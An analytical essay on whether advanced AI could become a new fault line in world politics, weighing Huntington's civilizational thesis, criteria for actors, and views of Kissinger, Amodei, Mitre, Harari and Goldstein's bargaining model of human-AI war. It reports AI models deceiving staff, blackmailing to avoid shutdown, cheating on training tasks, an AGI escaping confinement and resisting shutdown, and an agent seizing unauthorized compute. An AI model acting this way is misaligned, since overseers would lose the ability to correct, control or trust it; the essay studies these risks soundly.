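# Is advanced AI a new geopolitical or civilizational fault line?

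## What makes a fault line, and what counts as an actor

A fault line in world politics is a lasting division between groups that predicts who fights, helps or distrusts whom. The split between the communist and capitalist blocs was one for about forty years. Some writers now expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to create another, between AI systems and humans of all countries. Others expect AI to work within existing divisions, such as the rivalry between the United States and China. The question has become practical because AI systems now carry out long tasks by themselves, companies and armed forces rely on them, and governments regard them as both a source of power and a danger. How one defines "fault line" and "actor" partly determines whether to prepare for a new participant in world politics or for sharper versions of old rivalries.

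### Huntington's fault lines

The best-known theory of fault lines comes from Samuel Huntington (1927–2008), an American political scientist who taught at Harvard. Just after the Cold War, when scholars wanted a new account of world politics, *The Clash of Civilizations?* (Huntington, 1993) proposed one based on culture. Huntington argued that European wars were fought first between princes, then between nations after the French Revolution, and then between ideologies after the Russian Revolution. He expected the next conflicts to be between civilizations. States would remain the most powerful actors, but culture would determine most of their conflicts and alliances.

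For Huntington, a civilization is the broadest cultural identity people have short of the one that sets humans apart from other species. Someone living in Rome might identify as a Roman, an Italian, a Catholic, a European and a Westerner, and "Westerner" is the civilizational identity. He counted seven or eight civilizations: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African. A division between humans and AI would lie one level beyond these, where his scale stops. In 1993 humanity as a whole had no other party to define itself against, so that level played no part in his theory.

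Huntington gave several reasons for expecting conflict along these fault lines. Differences of religion and history are centuries old, and growing contact makes people more aware of them. Modernization weakens local and national loyalties, and religion fills the gap. Western power, then at its peak, also pushed other societies back to their own roots. The reason that applies most directly to AI is that people choose their side in an ideological conflict but are mostly born into it in a civilizational one, so that, as Huntington wrote, a communist can become a democrat but a Russian cannot become an Estonian. A line between humans and machines would be even harder to cross.

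Huntington (1996), in *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order*, explains how fault line conflicts spread. These are conflicts between states or groups from different civilizations, and they become fault line wars when they turn violent. In an ordinary communal war, group A fights group B, and groups C, D and E have no reason to join unless someone attacks their interests. In a fault line war, group A1 fights group B1, and each appeals to its relatives, A2 and A3 on one side and B2 and B3 on the other. This is called kin-country rallying, which Nossal (2018), in *The Kin-Country Thesis Revisited*, regards as a novel element in the study of international relations. Huntington's main example was Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Local groups in Bosnia did the fighting, the governments of Serbia and Croatia supported them, and Germany, Russia and the Islamic states were more distantly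 involved. The outer parties sent help but also tried to restrain the fighters, because they did not want to be drawn into the war.

Bosnia is also a difficult case for the theory, because it is hard to tell how far religious identity was a cause of the war and how far it was a result. By Huntington's own account, Bosnian Muslims were highly secular before the war, and marriages between the communities were common. Religious identity hardened once the fighting began.

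Some of Huntington's predictions were concrete enough to check. He expected conflicts between civilizations to be more frequent, longer and more violent than conflicts within them, and the next world war, if there was one, to be between civilizations. By the same reasoning, he thought violence between Russia and Ukraine was unlikely, since both peoples are Slavic and mainly Orthodox. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A defender of Huntington can reply that his 1993 article also draws the eastern edge of Western Christianity through the middle of Ukraine. *Clash of Civilizations—or Clash Within Civilizations?*, a later commentary in American Interest, counts the conflict in Ukraine as a fault line conflict for this reason, though it concedes that civilizations have not united into political blocs. But if the theory is compatible with both peace and war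 between the same two countries, it doesn't predict either one.

### What the statistical tests found

Huntington argued from cases, which cannot settle the matter because there are also many wars inside civilizations, such as Iran against Iraq or Ethiopia against Eritrea. *Identity and Conflict* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2006) shows why the count needs a baseline, using militarized disputes between states (threats, displays or uses of force) since the Second World War. About 84% of all possible pairs of states cross a civilizational boundary, but only about 63% of the disputes did. In a given year, 0.40% of the mixed pairs had a dispute, compared with 1.21% of the pairs within a single civilization.

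That comparison is still too simple, because states of one civilization tend to be neighbours, and neighbours have more to quarrel about. Researchers therefore take every pair of states in every year and estimate an equation of roughly this form:

log-odds of conflict = a + b × (different civilizations) + c × (distance, power, alliances, regime type and so on)

If Huntington is right, b should be positive even after the other terms account for the effects of geography and ordinary power politics.

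Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, ran such a test on militarized disputes from 1950 to 1992. After controlling for shared borders, relative power, alliances, democracy and trade, they found that pairs of states from different civilizations were no more likely to have a dispute than other pairs. Disputes between the West and Islam were no more common than those between or within most other groups. Only pairs within the West had significantly fewer disputes. Civilization did help predict which states were allied, so the theory fared better on alliances than on disputes. If culture shapes alliances and alliances prevent disputes, controlling for alliances could hide some of culture's influence. Russett and colleagues looked for such indirect effects and found none of importance.

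*Clear and Present Strangers* (Henderson and Tucker, 2001) found a similar result over a longer period, examining interstate wars from 1816 to 1992 in three parts. Before 1946, states of similar civilizations were more likely to fight each other than states of different ones. Civilization membership made no significant difference during the Cold War, as Huntington would expect, since he held that ideology dominated then. It also made no significant difference from 1989 to 1992, but four years is a very short period for studying something as rare as war between states.

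Chiozza (2002), in *Is There a Clash of Civilizations?*, extended the period to 1997 and counted crises and non-violent disputes as well as armed ones. The data covered 400,165 pair-years, of which only 3,142 had a conflict. Standard methods underestimate the probability of events this rare, so Chiozza corrected for this. Mixed pairs were again no more prone to conflict than pairs from the same civilization, including in the first eight years after the Cold War. Chiozza also tested whether civilizational difference makes conflict more likely when combined with other factors, such as a common border. The difference did change the effects of borders and regime type, but not by enough to make mixed pairs more prone to conflict than the others.

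Because Huntington had bloody wars in mind rather than crises and diplomatic quarrels, *Birds of a Feather Flock Apart?* (Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2010) repeated Chiozza's analysis with wars only. The coefficient for different civilizations was −2.516, so mixed pairs were generally less likely to be at war. The model adds 1.636 if the mixed pair shares a border and 1.021 if its members belonged to opposite Cold War blocs. For a pair with both features, the sum is +0.141, leaving aside the model's smaller terms. If civilizational difference raised the risk of war at all, it did so where a shared border and a superpower rivalry were already present.

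Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, replied to Russett and colleagues that well over 90% of the period they studied fell within the Cold War, while his thesis concerned the world after it. This objection is fair but not decisive. He also complained that they had counted only conflicts between states, when most recent wars involve armed groups. Che (2019), in *The Clash of Civilizations?*, addressed both points by studying conflicts from 1989 to 2015 in which a state fought another state or an armed group, and again found no significant effect of civilization. But Che included each pair only from the first year in which its fighting killed at least 25 people to the last such year, so the study compares years of fighting with lulls in the same conflicts. Because it leaves out pairs that never fought, it cannot show whether a difference of civilization makes a war more likely to start.

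Research on conflicts within states offers little support for Huntington's thesis. Fox (2001), in *Two Civilizations and Ethnic Conflict*, found that the worldwide ratio of civilizational to other ethnic conflicts had hardly changed since the Cold War. Henderson, in *Not letting evidence get in the way of assumptions*, found, using data up to 1999, that many of the period's ethnic and religious conflicts took place within civilizations.

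The main contrary result is more recent. *Clash of civilizations demystified* (Gokmen, 2019) finds that states of different civilizations were more likely to come into conflict before and after the Cold War, but not during it, when ideology and the superpower camps suppressed the difference. Language mattered most, rather than religion, which Huntington put at the centre. The finding on the years before the Cold War contradicts Henderson and Tucker, perhaps because they counted only wars. An early draft, *Clash of Civilizations* (Gokmen, 2011), also counted displays of force. In that draft, the raw share of disputes that crossed civilizations fell from 65% during the Cold War to 60% afterwards, so the support for Huntington appears only after controlling for other factors. Gartzke and Gleditsch, who also studied language, found that states with the same main language had more disputes between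 1950 and 2001.

Allies are another complication, which matters for a theory about rallying. The data Chiozza used record the 1991 Gulf War as a war between the United States and Iraq and leave out the rest of the coalition. When Jakobsen and Jakobsen added all the intervening states and extended the period to 2005, 64.4% of the warring pairs crossed a civilizational boundary, compared with 55.3% in Chiozza's broader set of conflicts. They had no data to control for other factors. Even 64.4% is well below the figure of about 84% expected if civilization had no bearing on who fights.

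On balance, the tests are evidence against civilization as a predictor of who fights whom. But for the years after 1989, there is less evidence than the number of studies suggests, and Gokmen's result leaves the question open.

### Three conditions for a fault line

The same tests suggest three requirements for any proposed fault line, including one between humans and AI. The sides must be identifiable. Membership in a side must predict who helps whom, and it must still do so after accounting for older divisions, such as borders, power, alliances and form of government.

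The sides of a civilizational fault line are hard to identify. Gartzke and Gleditsch object that Huntington seems to have drawn some of the boundaries by looking at where people were fighting. He puts Catholics and Orthodox Christians in separate civilizations, apparently because of the recent wars in the Balkans, but puts Catholics and Protestants in the same one despite the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Boundaries drawn from conflicts cannot be used to predict those conflicts, so the sides need to be identified by something an observer could have checked beforehand, such as language or religion.

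The condition about help separates a fault line from an ordinary quarrel. Any two parties can fight over a river or a debt. A fault line exists when outsiders with no stake in the river take sides according to what they are. (Political scientists who study parties and elections ask for more before they speak of a cleavage: a social base, a shared identity and organisations that represent it.)

Humans and AI systems are easy to tell apart, so a human–AI division meets the identification condition more easily than civilizations do. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Suppose that AI systems built in the United States always help Americans and that AI systems built in China always help the Chinese. The older division between the countries would then explain whom each system helps, and knowing that a party is a machine would add nothing. The human–AI line would predict something new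 only if the American and Chinese systems helped each other against their makers, or if Americans and Chinese joined forces against both sets of systems. Nobody has 400,000 pair-years of data on this, so the evidence has to come from experiments on AI models, published scenarios and the behaviour of governments so far.

### How scholars decide what is an actor

A fault line needs parties, and scholars of international relations have already had to decide whether entities other than states, such as companies, the European Union and armed groups, can be parties. They define an actor as an entity they must count separately in world politics because it forms goals, acts on them and affects others. To decide whether an entity qualifies, they have looked for goals of its own, autonomy, resources or influence, and recognition by others.

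An entity has goals of its own if they are not reducible to those of its members or sponsors. For example, an oil company has at least one such goal if it lobbies against sanctions that its home government wants to keep.

Most disputes over what counts as an actor concern autonomy, the ability to act on one's goals without someone else's permission. Early in the breakup of Yugoslavia, as Huntington recounts, Germany induced the other eleven members of the European Community to follow it in recognizing Slovenia and Croatia. One can describe this as a decision of the Community or as a German policy that the other members adopted. The case for treating the bloc as an actor is clearer in trade talks, because the European Commission negotiates for all the members and none of them may strike a separate deal. Armed groups also vary in autonomy. The insurgency that began in Kashmir in 1989 was led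 by a relatively secular organisation and backed by Pakistan, which later moved its support to Islamist groups. A group that depends on a sponsor who can drop it is closer to an instrument than one that raises its own money and finds its own recruits.

Resources and influence are easier to observe. The English East India Company had an army. For armed groups, researchers often use a crude threshold. The Uppsala data on which Che relied include a conflict once it has killed 25 people in battle in a year. Recognition can take the form of membership in an organization or a signed agreement. The European Union is a member of the World Trade Organization alongside its member states. In July 1995, Russian leaders reached a demilitarization agreement with Chechen leaders whose claim to statehood they rejected.

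None of the four marks requires a body, a territory or consciousness, so they don't rule out software from the start. Each comes in degrees, and an entity can have one without the others. For instance, people may recognize something as an actor even if it has no goals of its own, which could happen with machines that talk. Some theorists require more. Toni Erskine, for example, holds that an actor must be able to examine and revise the reasons that guide it.

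### Four readings of the claim about AI

AI research and world politics use some similar terms in different senses. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages. The term describes how the software works, and an AI agent that books flights for its owner is not an actor in the sense above. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. The term refers to ability, and a system with that ability could still pursue only the goals its users set. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if its behaviour or goals depart from what its makers or users intend.

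People who disagree about whether AI is a new fault line mean at least four different things by the term. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid without anyone at the company telling it to.

If AI is a party in world politics, the intruder is the AI system itself, and Washington and Beijing share a problem. They might exchange information about it or agree on how to shut such systems down. If AI is an instrument of existing rivals, Beijing will treat the break-in as an American attack, or as American negligence nearly equivalent to one, and the two governments will trust each other less.

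AI could also be seen as an issue that divides people. The quarrel after the break-in would then be between those who want to stop building such systems and those who want to continue. Both countries would have people in each camp, and an American and a Chinese engineer might be on the same side. Finally, AI may not be an actor at all. In that case, any culprit would be among the people who built, sold and supervised the system, and speculation about what the AI wanted mainly helps them escape blame.

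Several of these readings can be true together. Nuclear weapons sharpened the rivalry between the superpowers and also divided the public in many countries, and neither effect depended on treating the weapons as a party. Only two of the readings contradict each other outright, the one that AI is a party in world politics and the one that it is not an actor. That disagreement may be partly about timing, because someone who expects AGI to become a party can accept that today's AI agents are tools.

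## The view that AI is a new party in world politics

The idea that AI could become a party of its own has support in the political and business establishment. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, worked on the idea with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, until Kissinger's death in 2023. Others who take it seriously include a director at RAND, a public policy research organization, and the head of the AI company Anthropic. Most of them are thinking of future systems rather than today's AI agents, and they disagree about what the new party would be like.

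### The balance of power

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) start *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* from the balance of power. This is the tendency of states to arm and form alliances so that none of them can dominate the rest. They think it has held for the last few centuries partly because the players were inherently equal. If humans keep making the decisions and AI only informs and advises, they think countries can still expect some stability, because countries share norms of conduct. But if AI becomes a "practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities", Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect an unfamiliar imbalance to replace the old balance.

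Kissinger and colleagues' discussion of war helps explain why an AI's independence would matter so much. Wars between humans usually end when one side can no longer bear the pain. An AI feels no pain and has no notion of honour or triumph, so its opponents could not tell what would make it stop. They compare it to a chess program with no rule for when the game ends, which might play on to the last pawn. An AI might equally never go to war, and instead settle disputes by calculating how much territory each side should hand over. A threat to its data centres could provoke it, though land alone probably would not.

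The claim about equality is the weakest step in the argument. States have never been equal in strength, and weak ones have often kept their independence by combining against a strong one. A very powerful AI would therefore not end the balance of power just by being powerful. States might combine against it, which would give Americans and Chinese a reason to be on the same side. The point about motives is harder to answer, because a government can deter or bargain with another party only if it knows roughly what that party wants and fears.

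Kissinger and colleagues raise the independence of AI as a possibility, not a prediction, in an article that also covers AI weapons, diplomacy and the race between states to build AI more intelligent than humans. In another of their scenarios, AI companies form alliances and take over the functions of states. In a third, small groups, some of them religious, use their own AI to govern and defend themselves. They also hope that governments might accept AI as an impartial mediator. An AI mediator with its own judgment would be a separate party in world politics, but not an enemy.

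None of this requires AI to have moral standing. In a passage from their book *Genesis* (2024), quoted in a review by the blog Bayesian Investor (2024), the three men argue that AIs probably cannot have dignity, since they are not born, do not die and feel no fear, and that people should regard them philosophically as something like literary characters. When the book came out, Schmidt said that humanity could become "the dog" to AI's human, Axios (2024) reported. The two statements are compatible because AI could have power over people without having dignity.

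### A country in a data centre

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, presents a similar worry as an exercise for a national security adviser. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He imagines a new country appearing around 2027 with 50 million people, roughly the population of South Korea. All of them are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and they take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take.

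The exercise is based on Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works on its own on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, either separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could be one or two years away, but that it could take much longer.

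Amodei's adviser would worry about five things:

- what the country wants, and whether it could dominate the world by force or influence
- whether terrorists could hire its people as mercenaries, if those people simply follow instructions
- whether a dictator or a company that controls the country could use it to seize power
- whether it would cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it only traded peacefully
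- whether the rapid changes it brings would destabilize the world in other ways

Only the question of what Amodei's country wants treats AI as a party in its own right. In the cases of the terrorists and the dictator, AI gives humans the ability to pursue their own goals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized the exercise as a warning about "AI with nation-state power", which blurs this difference. The United States has had weapons that can destroy nations since the 1940s, and those weapons did not become a new party in world politics. The size and speed of Amodei's country are good reasons to think AI will matter a great deal, but they don't make it an actor.

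RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are a practical counterpart to Amodei's exercise. Participants simulate a meeting of the senior officials on the US National Security Council, who have to recommend what the government should do.

### How AI could come to have goals of its own

To be a party in world politics, AI needs goals that its makers did not give it. Amodei rejects two opposite opinions about whether this will happen. Some people think it is impossible, because companies train models to do what humans ask, and nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning on its owner. Amodei replies that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that models have already deceived people, blackmailed them and cheated on tasks.

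Others think AI will inevitably seek power. They argue that a model trained on many different tasks learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and then seeks power in the real world. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument for a proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but researchers at Anthropic have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they train on.

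His own, more moderate view is that training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. He doesn't think one needs a specific story of how this happens, but suggests that a model might, for example, imitate the AI rebellions in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

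Amodei's evidence includes several of Anthropic's experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions. When they told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same. In another experiment, Claude cheated on training tasks after researchers told it not to, and then began behaving badly in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person.

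Critics say that such experiments entrap the models. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used the company's real training environments. His answer is reasonable, but a model that resists its operators in one situation does not necessarily have lasting goals that other governments would have to take into account.

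In March 2025, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, told a US Senate subcommittee about a more dramatic way this could happen. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists "artificial entities" as the fourth problem. AGI might have so much autonomy and agency that it would count as "an independent actor on the global stage". He asked the senators to imagine an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes confinement and operates across cyberspace, beyond human control. His written testimony adds that such an AGI could be misaligned and, in the extreme, could resist attempts to turn it off. The hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), shows that he left this out when he spoke. In the spoken version, an AGI could therefore be an independent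 actor whether or not it was misaligned.

Mitre, who was giving his own views rather than RAND's, described four other problems, and in all of them humans remain the main actors:

- A country might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back.
- Power might shift towards the countries that are best at putting AGI to use.
- People without expertise might learn from AGI how to make dangerous weapons.
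- The race to build AGI might itself lead to war.

Much of the hearing was about keeping ahead of China. A witness from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, told the senators that China led on data, the two countries were tied on algorithms, and the United States led only on computing power. Mitre's fourth problem doesn't fit easily into a discussion of competition with China. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a later talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on others. For example, a government that hurries to build AGI because it fears its rival will get a wonder weapon first has less time to make sure that its own AGI stays under control.

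People can also lose control of an AI that has not escaped. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (November 2025), Schmidt imagines an attacker who uses AI to disrupt a city's power grid for a limited time. The AI goes further than intended, and the attacker can no longer stop it. In another example, a business owner leaves an AI agent to improve a supply chain overnight. The agent works out that it has to keep running to finish the task, and by morning it has taken far more of the company's computing resources than anyone authorized. Schmidt argues that such cases are becoming more likely because models now reason in steps and act on their plans. Companies also release some models in a form that anyone can modify and run, so no single country controls them.

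In both examples, a human supplies the goal but loses control of how the AI pursues it. That alone does not make the AI an actor, since a person can also lose control of a forest fire they lit. An AI agent would have a much better claim to being an actor if it kept pursuing its aim for months, found ways around obstacles and responded to offers or threats.

### Harari's mercenaries

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that leaders overlook these possibilities because they still think of AI as a tool. He made this argument in January 2026 at Davos, the annual meeting of political and business leaders, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but Harari describes AI as a knife that can make that decision itself and invent new kinds of knives. He argues that AI can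 also lie and manipulate, because anything that wants to survive learns to do so, and AI agents have shown that they can acquire a will to survive.

Harari argues that humans came to rule the world because words allowed thousands of strangers to cooperate in armies and religions. If AI becomes better with words than humans are, he says, it will take over whatever consists of words, including law and much of religion. He also describes an old conflict between people who give supreme authority to words and people who put feelings such as love first, and he expects it to become a conflict between humans and AIs. Of these writers, Harari comes closest to describing a human–AI division in Huntington's sense, with culture as the dividing line.

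Harari uses the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century king of the Britons, to show how a servant can become a rival. Vortigern's people were losing to the Picts and the Scots, so he brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries, who won the war for him. They then noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and they took it over. Harari says everyone understands that human mercenaries might rebel, but leaders who want AI to fight their wars hardly consider that it could take power from them.

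Harari acknowledges that the story is part myth, and his comparison has two gaps. He says in the same speech that AIs have no mind and that there is no evidence they feel anything, so it is unclear what would motivate them as the desire for land motivated the Saxons. His best candidate is the will to survive, which Anthropic's shutdown experiment gives some support. The Saxons also shared a language and a homeland before they became mercenaries, which made it easier for them to act together against the king. AI systems from competing companies may have no such bond.

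### An actor by function

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet argue in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that some AI systems already form a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They call this a functional claim, meaning that it concerns the role these systems play and leaves open what they want, whether they are conscious and whether they have moral status. Their precedent is the company. Officials and customers were already negotiating with companies and holding them to account, so the law came to treat companies as actors because it was practical, not because anyone thought they had souls.

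Under their test, something is an actor if others arrange their behaviour around it, treat what it produces as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Their examples include a fraud-detection system whose output leads a bank to freeze an account, and software that determines which job applicants advance. A market affects everyone but does not pass, because its prices result from many separate choices rather than the decisions of a single organized entity. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that the AI systems they describe are hard to understand even for their designers, and so deeply embedded in institutions that removing them would be disruptive.

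The test captures influence and a kind of recognition, but it leaves out goals and uses a minimal idea of autonomy. By itself, it would count traffic lights as an actor, since drivers have to plan around them and respond to each change, and cannot override them. The points about opacity and embeddedness would exclude traffic lights, but they would not show that the fraud-detection system is more than part of the bank. A customer with a frozen account complains to the bank, and the bank can change its software or buy another product. If this is difficult and expensive, the bank has less control than it would like, but the software still has no policy of its own.

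Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues focus mainly on how a country should govern AI. They propose checks and balances among the four kinds of actor, but only for liberal democracies with market economies. That leaves out China, so their model needs much more work before it can apply to world politics. It does help distinguish kinds of actor, such as people, states and enterprises, from camps. States fight other states and companies compete with other companies, so AI systems could become a fourth kind of actor and still be on different sides.

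### One party or many

The five accounts differ in who the new party would be, when it would appear and how it would behave towards humans.

| Account | The new party | When | Attitude to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and colleagues | A set of independent entities | A possible future | Unknown; they might fight, avoid war or mediate |
| Amodei | Millions of copies of a model, which he compares to one country | Perhaps within a few years | Anything from obedient to hostile |
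| Mitre | An AGI beyond human control | If AGI arrives | Possibly misaligned |
| Harari | Millions of AI "immigrants" | Already arriving | Disloyal to the host country |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Some of the AI systems that institutions rely on | Now | No attitude of their own |

Whether there would be a human–AI division depends most on whether AI systems would act as one party or many. A country has a government that can decide on war or peace for everyone in it, and it is not obvious that millions of AI systems would have anything similar. They may still behave alike, according to Amodei, because AI companies use much the same training methods, which may fail in the same way everywhere, and because nearly all systems may derive from a few base models. He therefore doubts that good AI systems would reliably keep bad ones in check. But AI systems could fail in the same way without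 forming an alliance.

If AI systems did not ally with one another, they would add new parties to world politics without creating a new fault line. An independent AI might protect a small state from its neighbour in return for electricity and a safe place for its data centres, while another AI might side with the neighbour. Each AI would be a new party in the full sense, because governments would have to count it separately, but nobody could tell which side a party was on just from knowing that it was an AI.

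The sooner the new party appears in these accounts, the less it resembles the actors that diplomats deal with. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point to existing systems, which have no goals of their own, while Kissinger and colleagues describe something that nobody can yet observe but that would be much more like a state.

Hostility matters less than it may seem, because an AI can harm people unintentionally, as Mitre notes, and two parties can go to war without hating each other. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, for instance, treats war between humans and AIs as a failure to reach or keep a bargain.

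### To whom AI is loyal

Harari's own speech raises the main difficulty for this view. He expects the AI immigrants to be loyal to a company or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States. If so, an American AI system in Brazil would extend American influence, and Brazilians who distrusted it would have a reason to distrust the United States. Harari also asks what would happen if the United States recognized AIs as legal persons able to run companies. A country that shut those companies out might have to cut itself off from the American financial system. That would be a dispute between states about AI, resembling the "Silicon Curtain" between rival digital blocs that Harari has warned of elsewhere.

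Harari's comparisons of AI to immigrants and to mercenaries lead to opposite predictions, since the immigrant serves a foreign owner while the mercenary abandons the employer and takes power. Both can hold if AI systems serve their owners at first, then act for themselves once they are strong enough or their owners are dependent enough. Vortigern's mercenaries also fought well for him at first. This is probably the best reading of Harari, but it makes his view hard to test, because during the first stage AI would behave exactly as it would if it were only an instrument.

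Even an AI rebellion might not divide humans from AIs. If American AI systems rebelled against their owners and Chinese ones did not, China might help the rebels, as Pakistan helped the insurgents in Kashmir, and the division would still be between the two countries.

The view that AI is a party is most convincing for a system that no government or company can control. In the earlier example, an American company's AI agent breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid. If the company can order the agent to stop, Beijing can take the matter up with Washington. If it can't, Beijing can't rely on a promise from Washington and has to deal with the AI itself or help the Americans shut it down. Beijing would then have to treat the AI as a party separate from the United States, even if the AI was neither conscious nor hostile.

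## What bargaining theory predicts for humans and AIs as rivals

A government facing an independent AI has to decide whether to fight it or negotiate with it. Political scientists have long studied why rivals fail to reach an agreement, and Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong has applied their work to AGI. He argues that humans and AIs would find it unusually hard to avoid war, even if both sides acted rationally.

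### War as a failed bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight. War causes losses on both sides, so both would do better if they agreed on its likely result in advance and skipped the fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the leaders didn't take one of these deals. It is not enough to point out that no world government prevented the war, or that both leaders expected to profit from it.

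Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, uses a version in which war destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. A and B dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share d of the pot. The value of war is then:

- for A: p(1 − d)
- for B: (1 − p)(1 − d)

A will accept any share above p(1 − d). B will accept any deal that leaves B more than (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share must be below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer any division between these two limits to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. (Goldstein's preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's value for war.) The difference between the limits is d, so the range is as wide as the share that war would destroy.

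If sides A and B are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, and A's share can settle anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If A is much stronger and would win nine times out of ten, the range moves up to between 0.72 and 0.92 but stays just as wide. Kissinger and colleagues worried that an independent AI would upset a balance among equals. In this model, unequal power changes each side's share but doesn't by itself give either side a reason to fight.

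The result requires that the sides can divide what is at stake and don't enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks that payments or concessions on other issues usually make a compromise possible even when a dispute looks indivisible, such as one over which prince should take a throne. Powell (2006) argues that the real problem in supposedly indivisible disputes is that the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon also finds it plausible that most leaders would rather have half of something for certain than a 50% chance of all of it, because they want to keep their territory and their power. That preference is harder to assume in an AI whose goals emerged from training.

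### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if the sides have different estimates of p. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.7, and war would again destroy a fifth of the pot. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and nobody can divide a pot of 1 so that both sides get 0.56. If they are less optimistic and each puts its chance at 0.6, each expects only 0.48, and an even split satisfies both. In general, a deal exists as long as the two estimates add up to less than 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 here, so the sides can disagree more and still make peace when a war would destroy more.

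Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. It could share what it knows, but the other side may not believe it, because every side has a reason to bluff. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that had found a secret way into a country's power grid would be in a similar position, since people would block it as soon as the AI proved it existed.

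Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war between humans and AIs would be hard to predict. Researchers test AI models with benchmarks, but a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the chance of winning a war. No such war has ever happened, and the fighting might be over information and control of the internet rather than land. Biological weapons might have no effect on the AIs. AI systems are also hard to understand, and one that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere.

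Most of these reasons show only that both sides would be uncertain. If neither side has any idea who would win, each might put its chances at 50% and make a deal. Goldstein recognizes this and offers further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may analyse the same data differently. Humans may be overconfident, especially if they think of AIs as docile servants nobody needs to bargain with. Each side may also bluff, and the bluffs would be hard to expose because AI capabilities are uncertain.

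Of these, only bluffing explains disagreement between fully rational sides. Fearon regards different readings of the same facts as a sign of limited rationality, and overconfidence is a mistake. Goldstein argues that war can occur even if both sides play their best strategies, but this part of his argument relies partly on human error. That may make it more realistic, since people do underestimate opponents, but it also means people could reduce the danger by taking AI capabilities seriously.

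Bargaining theory can't predict whether a particular war will happen, even when the conditions for war are present. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein therefore concludes that there is a significant chance of war, but doesn't estimate the probability.

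### Growing AI power

Two sides can agree about who would win and still fight if one of them is getting stronger, because that side cannot bind itself to keep a deal later. This is the commitment problem that Goldstein explains.

Suppose there are two periods, each with a pot worth 1. If humans and AIs fight in the first period, the winner keeps both pots, but the war destroys a fifth of each. The AI side's chance of winning is 0.2 now and will rise to 0.8 in the second period. Humans can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 from war now. If they keep the peace, they get at most the whole pot in the first period. In the second, the AI side can offer them just enough to prevent a war, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Peace is worth at most 1.16 to the humans, so they attack.

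A smaller rise in AI power would leave room for a deal:

| AI side's chance of winning later | Humans' value from war now | The most humans can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 0.65 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

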